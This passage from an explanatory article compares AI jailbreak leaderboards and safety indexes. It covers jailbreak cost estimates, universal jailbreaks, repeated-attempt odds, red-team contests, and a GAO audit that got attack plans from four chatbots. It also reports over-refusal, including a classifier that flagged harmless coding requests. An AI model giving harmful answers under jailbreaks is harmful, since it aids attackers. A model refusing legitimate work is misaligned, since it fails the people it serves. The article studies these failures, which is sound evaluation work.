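| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical limit. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. An attacker who kept drawing from the same pool would probably have to try hundreds more, and the limit reflects what that would cost. It can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method.

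The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the launch statement gives $24, apparently the testers' total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. Timm and colleagues also give $206 for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply before confirming one, and $954 for an attacker who skips the screening. The prices changed in their sensitivity checks, but Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest.

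Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5, although the launch statement says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. Their cost estimates for biology give all four models the same lower limit, $14,200, so an official worried only about biological weapons would have little reason to prefer one of them on cost. The automated graders were least reliable in biology, where they missed a third of the jailbreaks that human graders had identified. Across all domains they missed 24% and wrongly flagged 2% of the other answers, so the counts in the table are probably too low.

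The testers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because these cost much more to run. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so the leaderboard doesn't show how severe each jailbreak is.

### Credit for answering harmless requests

The Safety Index appeared on 1 December 2026. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) points out that a model refusing everything would come first if the index counted only refusals.

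The score draws on five sets of tests. Four come from the public evaluations FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The launch article lists 56 models, many more than FAR.AI tested.

OR-Bench measures over-refusal, using harmless requests with words that might make them look dangerous. aiXamine's *OR Bench*, a guide to the test, gives the example of asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an older test that pairs similar harmless requests with dangerous lookalikes, so a model can't do well by reacting to alarming words.

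Suppose, as an invented example, that such a score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones scores 95. A more cautious model that refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones scores about 89. The first model ranks higher even though it grants five times as many harmful requests. It may suit a company choosing an assistant for its staff, but a police force would probably prefer the second.

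Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It chose offensive cyber operations, weapons, self-harm and child safety from a wider list of risks it drew up with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies. It left bias and manipulation for later because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy because it depends so much on context. Sexual images made without consent are also left for a future version, so the index doesn't yet test for most of the abuse in the Grok scandal.

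The index is meant to help people choose models, but Artificial Analysis also tries to imitate a "motivated actor". It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without separate safety filters. The test is realistic for open models, because an attacker with a private copy would leave the filters out. The score is less useful to a hospital that plans to run an open model behind good filters, because the model was tested without them.

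Other indexes have similar names. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on areas such as governance and information sharing. Seven experts reviewed documents and survey responses for the summer edition, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index that measures how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities. This skill helps defenders, but it also makes a model more dangerous if its safeguards fail.

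### The worst attack and the average request

A basic safety test uses no attack and reports the share of a fixed set of requests that get a harmful answer. FAR.AI searched through many attacks for universal jailbreaks, meaning any that got harmful answers to at least 75% of a domain's requests. This search looked for the worst case among attacks but still averaged over requests. A jailbreak that worked on half the requests would not count as universal, although it might give a criminal the one answer they needed.

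The search across attacks follows the worst-case standard that Qi and colleagues associate with security research. An average is a better measure of over-refusal, because a model that wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests inconveniences people every day.

HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and its original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to them. A Stanford safety ranking sends the same requests without attacks, according to AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. The two evaluations also use different graders, so the attacks wouldn't be the only cause of a gap between their scores.

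For the Stanford ranking, *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined five benchmarks and tested 24 models. They wanted standard tests because developers were choosing which tests to report, and their selections were narrow and varied. One of the five benchmarks consists of 995 prompts from conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave. The ranking reuses these prompts as a fixed set, according to AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*. Every model therefore gets the same questions, but the set can't change in response to a new model, whereas the people who wrote the prompts could try something else when a model refused.

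Averages can also combine different dangers. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100 (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). A model could do badly on a virology test and still get a respectable overall score by doing well on the others.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, came closer to a pure worst-case test. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They obtained a feasible plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), which covered the report when it became public on 18 November. Two of the plans concerned bombs and two the electricity grid.

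Differences in method and timing may explain why GAO's result seems to conflict with FAR.AI's July tests, in which Claude and GPT models resisted the attacks. GAO needed only one usable plan from each product, while FAR.AI required an attack to work on most of a domain's requests. GAO also tested before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. GAO's results don't rank the four products, because it randomly assigned each one to one of two scenarios.

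FAR.AI's approach is limited too, because it sent only harmful requests. A model that refused everything would have tied for first place. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks after Anthropic had added the classifier that stopped Amazon's jailbreak and also flagged more harmless coding requests. Any protection the classifier gave would have helped Fable 5 on the leaderboard, which did not count harmless requests flagged by mistake.

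### Fifty attempts

A safeguard that rarely fails can still leave a persistent attacker with a good chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests on leading models, gives realistic values for p. In November 2026, the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows the formula's result for each.

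| Attempts | Gemini 4 Neon (p = 0.057) | GPT-6.2 Astra (p = 0.014) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 44% | 13% |
| 50 | 95% | 51% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 94% |

On a single attempt, Gemini is about four times as likely to fail as GPT. After 50 attempts it is less than twice as likely, and after 200 there is little difference. Under these assumptions, the better safeguards mostly delay an attacker, who would need about 51 attempts to have a 95% chance of success against Gemini and about 212 against GPT. The extra attempts may still matter, because they give the company more chances to notice the attack.

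Real attempts are not independent, however. If 57 of 1,000 prepared attacks always worked on a model and the other 943 never did, an attack chosen at random would succeed 5.7% of the time. Someone who picked one at random and repeated it 50 times would still have only a 5.7% chance of success, while someone who tried 50 different ones would have about a 95% chance. Most people would do something in between, because their second attempt would resemble their first. Timm and colleagues adjust for this in their cost estimates by giving less weight to jailbreaks that share most of their components, so ten variations on one idea count for little more than one.

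Attackers also vary in skill. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models. According to its site, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, a participant who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The average participant made over 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. This may be partly because many participants tried only a few times and a minority made most of the attempts. Still, the successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, so some had probably found methods they could reuse.

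The true chance can be higher than the formula gives, because a skilled attacker uses each refusal to improve the next attempt. It can also be lower, because a company that closes an account after ten suspicious requests prevents the other 40, unless the attacker opens another account or moves to another model. The 95% and 51% therefore illustrate how small risks accumulate and are not forecasts for a particular attacker.

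### What a moderation team would count

Trust-and-safety staff would want to know how much harmful material reaches people. Suppose one service blocks 99% of forbidden requests but receives 100,000 of them a day, and another blocks 95% but receives 1,000. The first has the better refusal rate but lets through 1,000 harmful answers a day, 20 times as many as the second, which lets through 50.

Moderators would also ask how many people saw each item, how long it stayed up and how many banned users came back. Their version of over-refusal is the number of innocent posts they removed or customers they banned by mistake. An image posted under a woman's own photo would probably count for much more in these figures than a threatening letter that only its writer has seen.

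Neither ranking can supply such numbers, because only the company knows how many harmful requests its customers send and what happens to the accounts afterwards. A refusal test also misses some other safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, counts monitoring and access control as safeguards, alongside methods that change the model's training. A model that often fails a refusal test may do less damage if its developer offers it only to vetted laboratories.

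Counting harmful material works badly for rare disasters. A company might record no successful request for a chemical weapon for three years, and then one that leads to hundreds of deaths. FAR.AI's search for a reliable jailbreak gives an earlier warning of that kind of harm than any count of past incidents. Sexual images and harassment are common, so counting what reached people is more useful for them than measuring how hard a jailbreak is to find, especially when users don't need one.

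### Whether the name decided the method

The two rankings fit the usual contrast fairly well. The one called "security" assumes an attacker and reports a price, while the one called "safety" averages over requests and penalises over-refusal. But the Safety Index also includes an adversarial test, and its "motivated actor" is a term that would fit in a security manual. The full title of one of its components, *FORTRESS* (2025), refers to both "National Security and Public Safety". FAR.AI subtitled its launch statement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

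Other testers also use "safety" and "security" without following the supposed difference in method. Gray Swan calls its tests "safety tests" even though many are jailbreak attempts. The technology company F5 publishes a Comprehensive AI Security Index. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* describes the index as a measure of how easily common attacks can make a model produce harmful or policy-violating output, which is close to what the adversarial part of the Safety Index measures.

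The American government's testing centre has had no "safety" in its name since June 2025, but in October 2026 Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark, made with the centre's help, called *DualChem: Evaluating AI Safety in Dual-Use Chemistry*. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, explains that the benchmark tests whether models help with chemistry that could serve either research or harm, and that developers have to balance safeguards against beneficial uses. The benchmark therefore deals with the same trade-off as the Safety Index, though a centre devoted to security and standards helped to make it.

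The purpose of each ranking explains its method better than its name does. FAR.AI wanted to show governments and the public where an attacker would go, so it looked for the cheapest way in and suggested that officials use its minimum standard when buying AI. Artificial Analysis wanted to help customers choose a model, and customers lose time and money when a model refuses legitimate work. Either organisation could have run the same tests under the other's label.

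The names may still influence what readers expect. Someone who opens a "security" leaderboard may not ask how many harmless requests the winner refused. That would be a mistake by the standards of computer security, where engineers routinely judge spam filters and intrusion alarms by their false alarms as well as by what they miss. FAR.AI could add harmless requests to its leaderboard without changing the title.

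Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated adversarial techniques to the Safety Index, and FAR.AI plans for later versions of its standard to add attacks that adapt to a model's replies.
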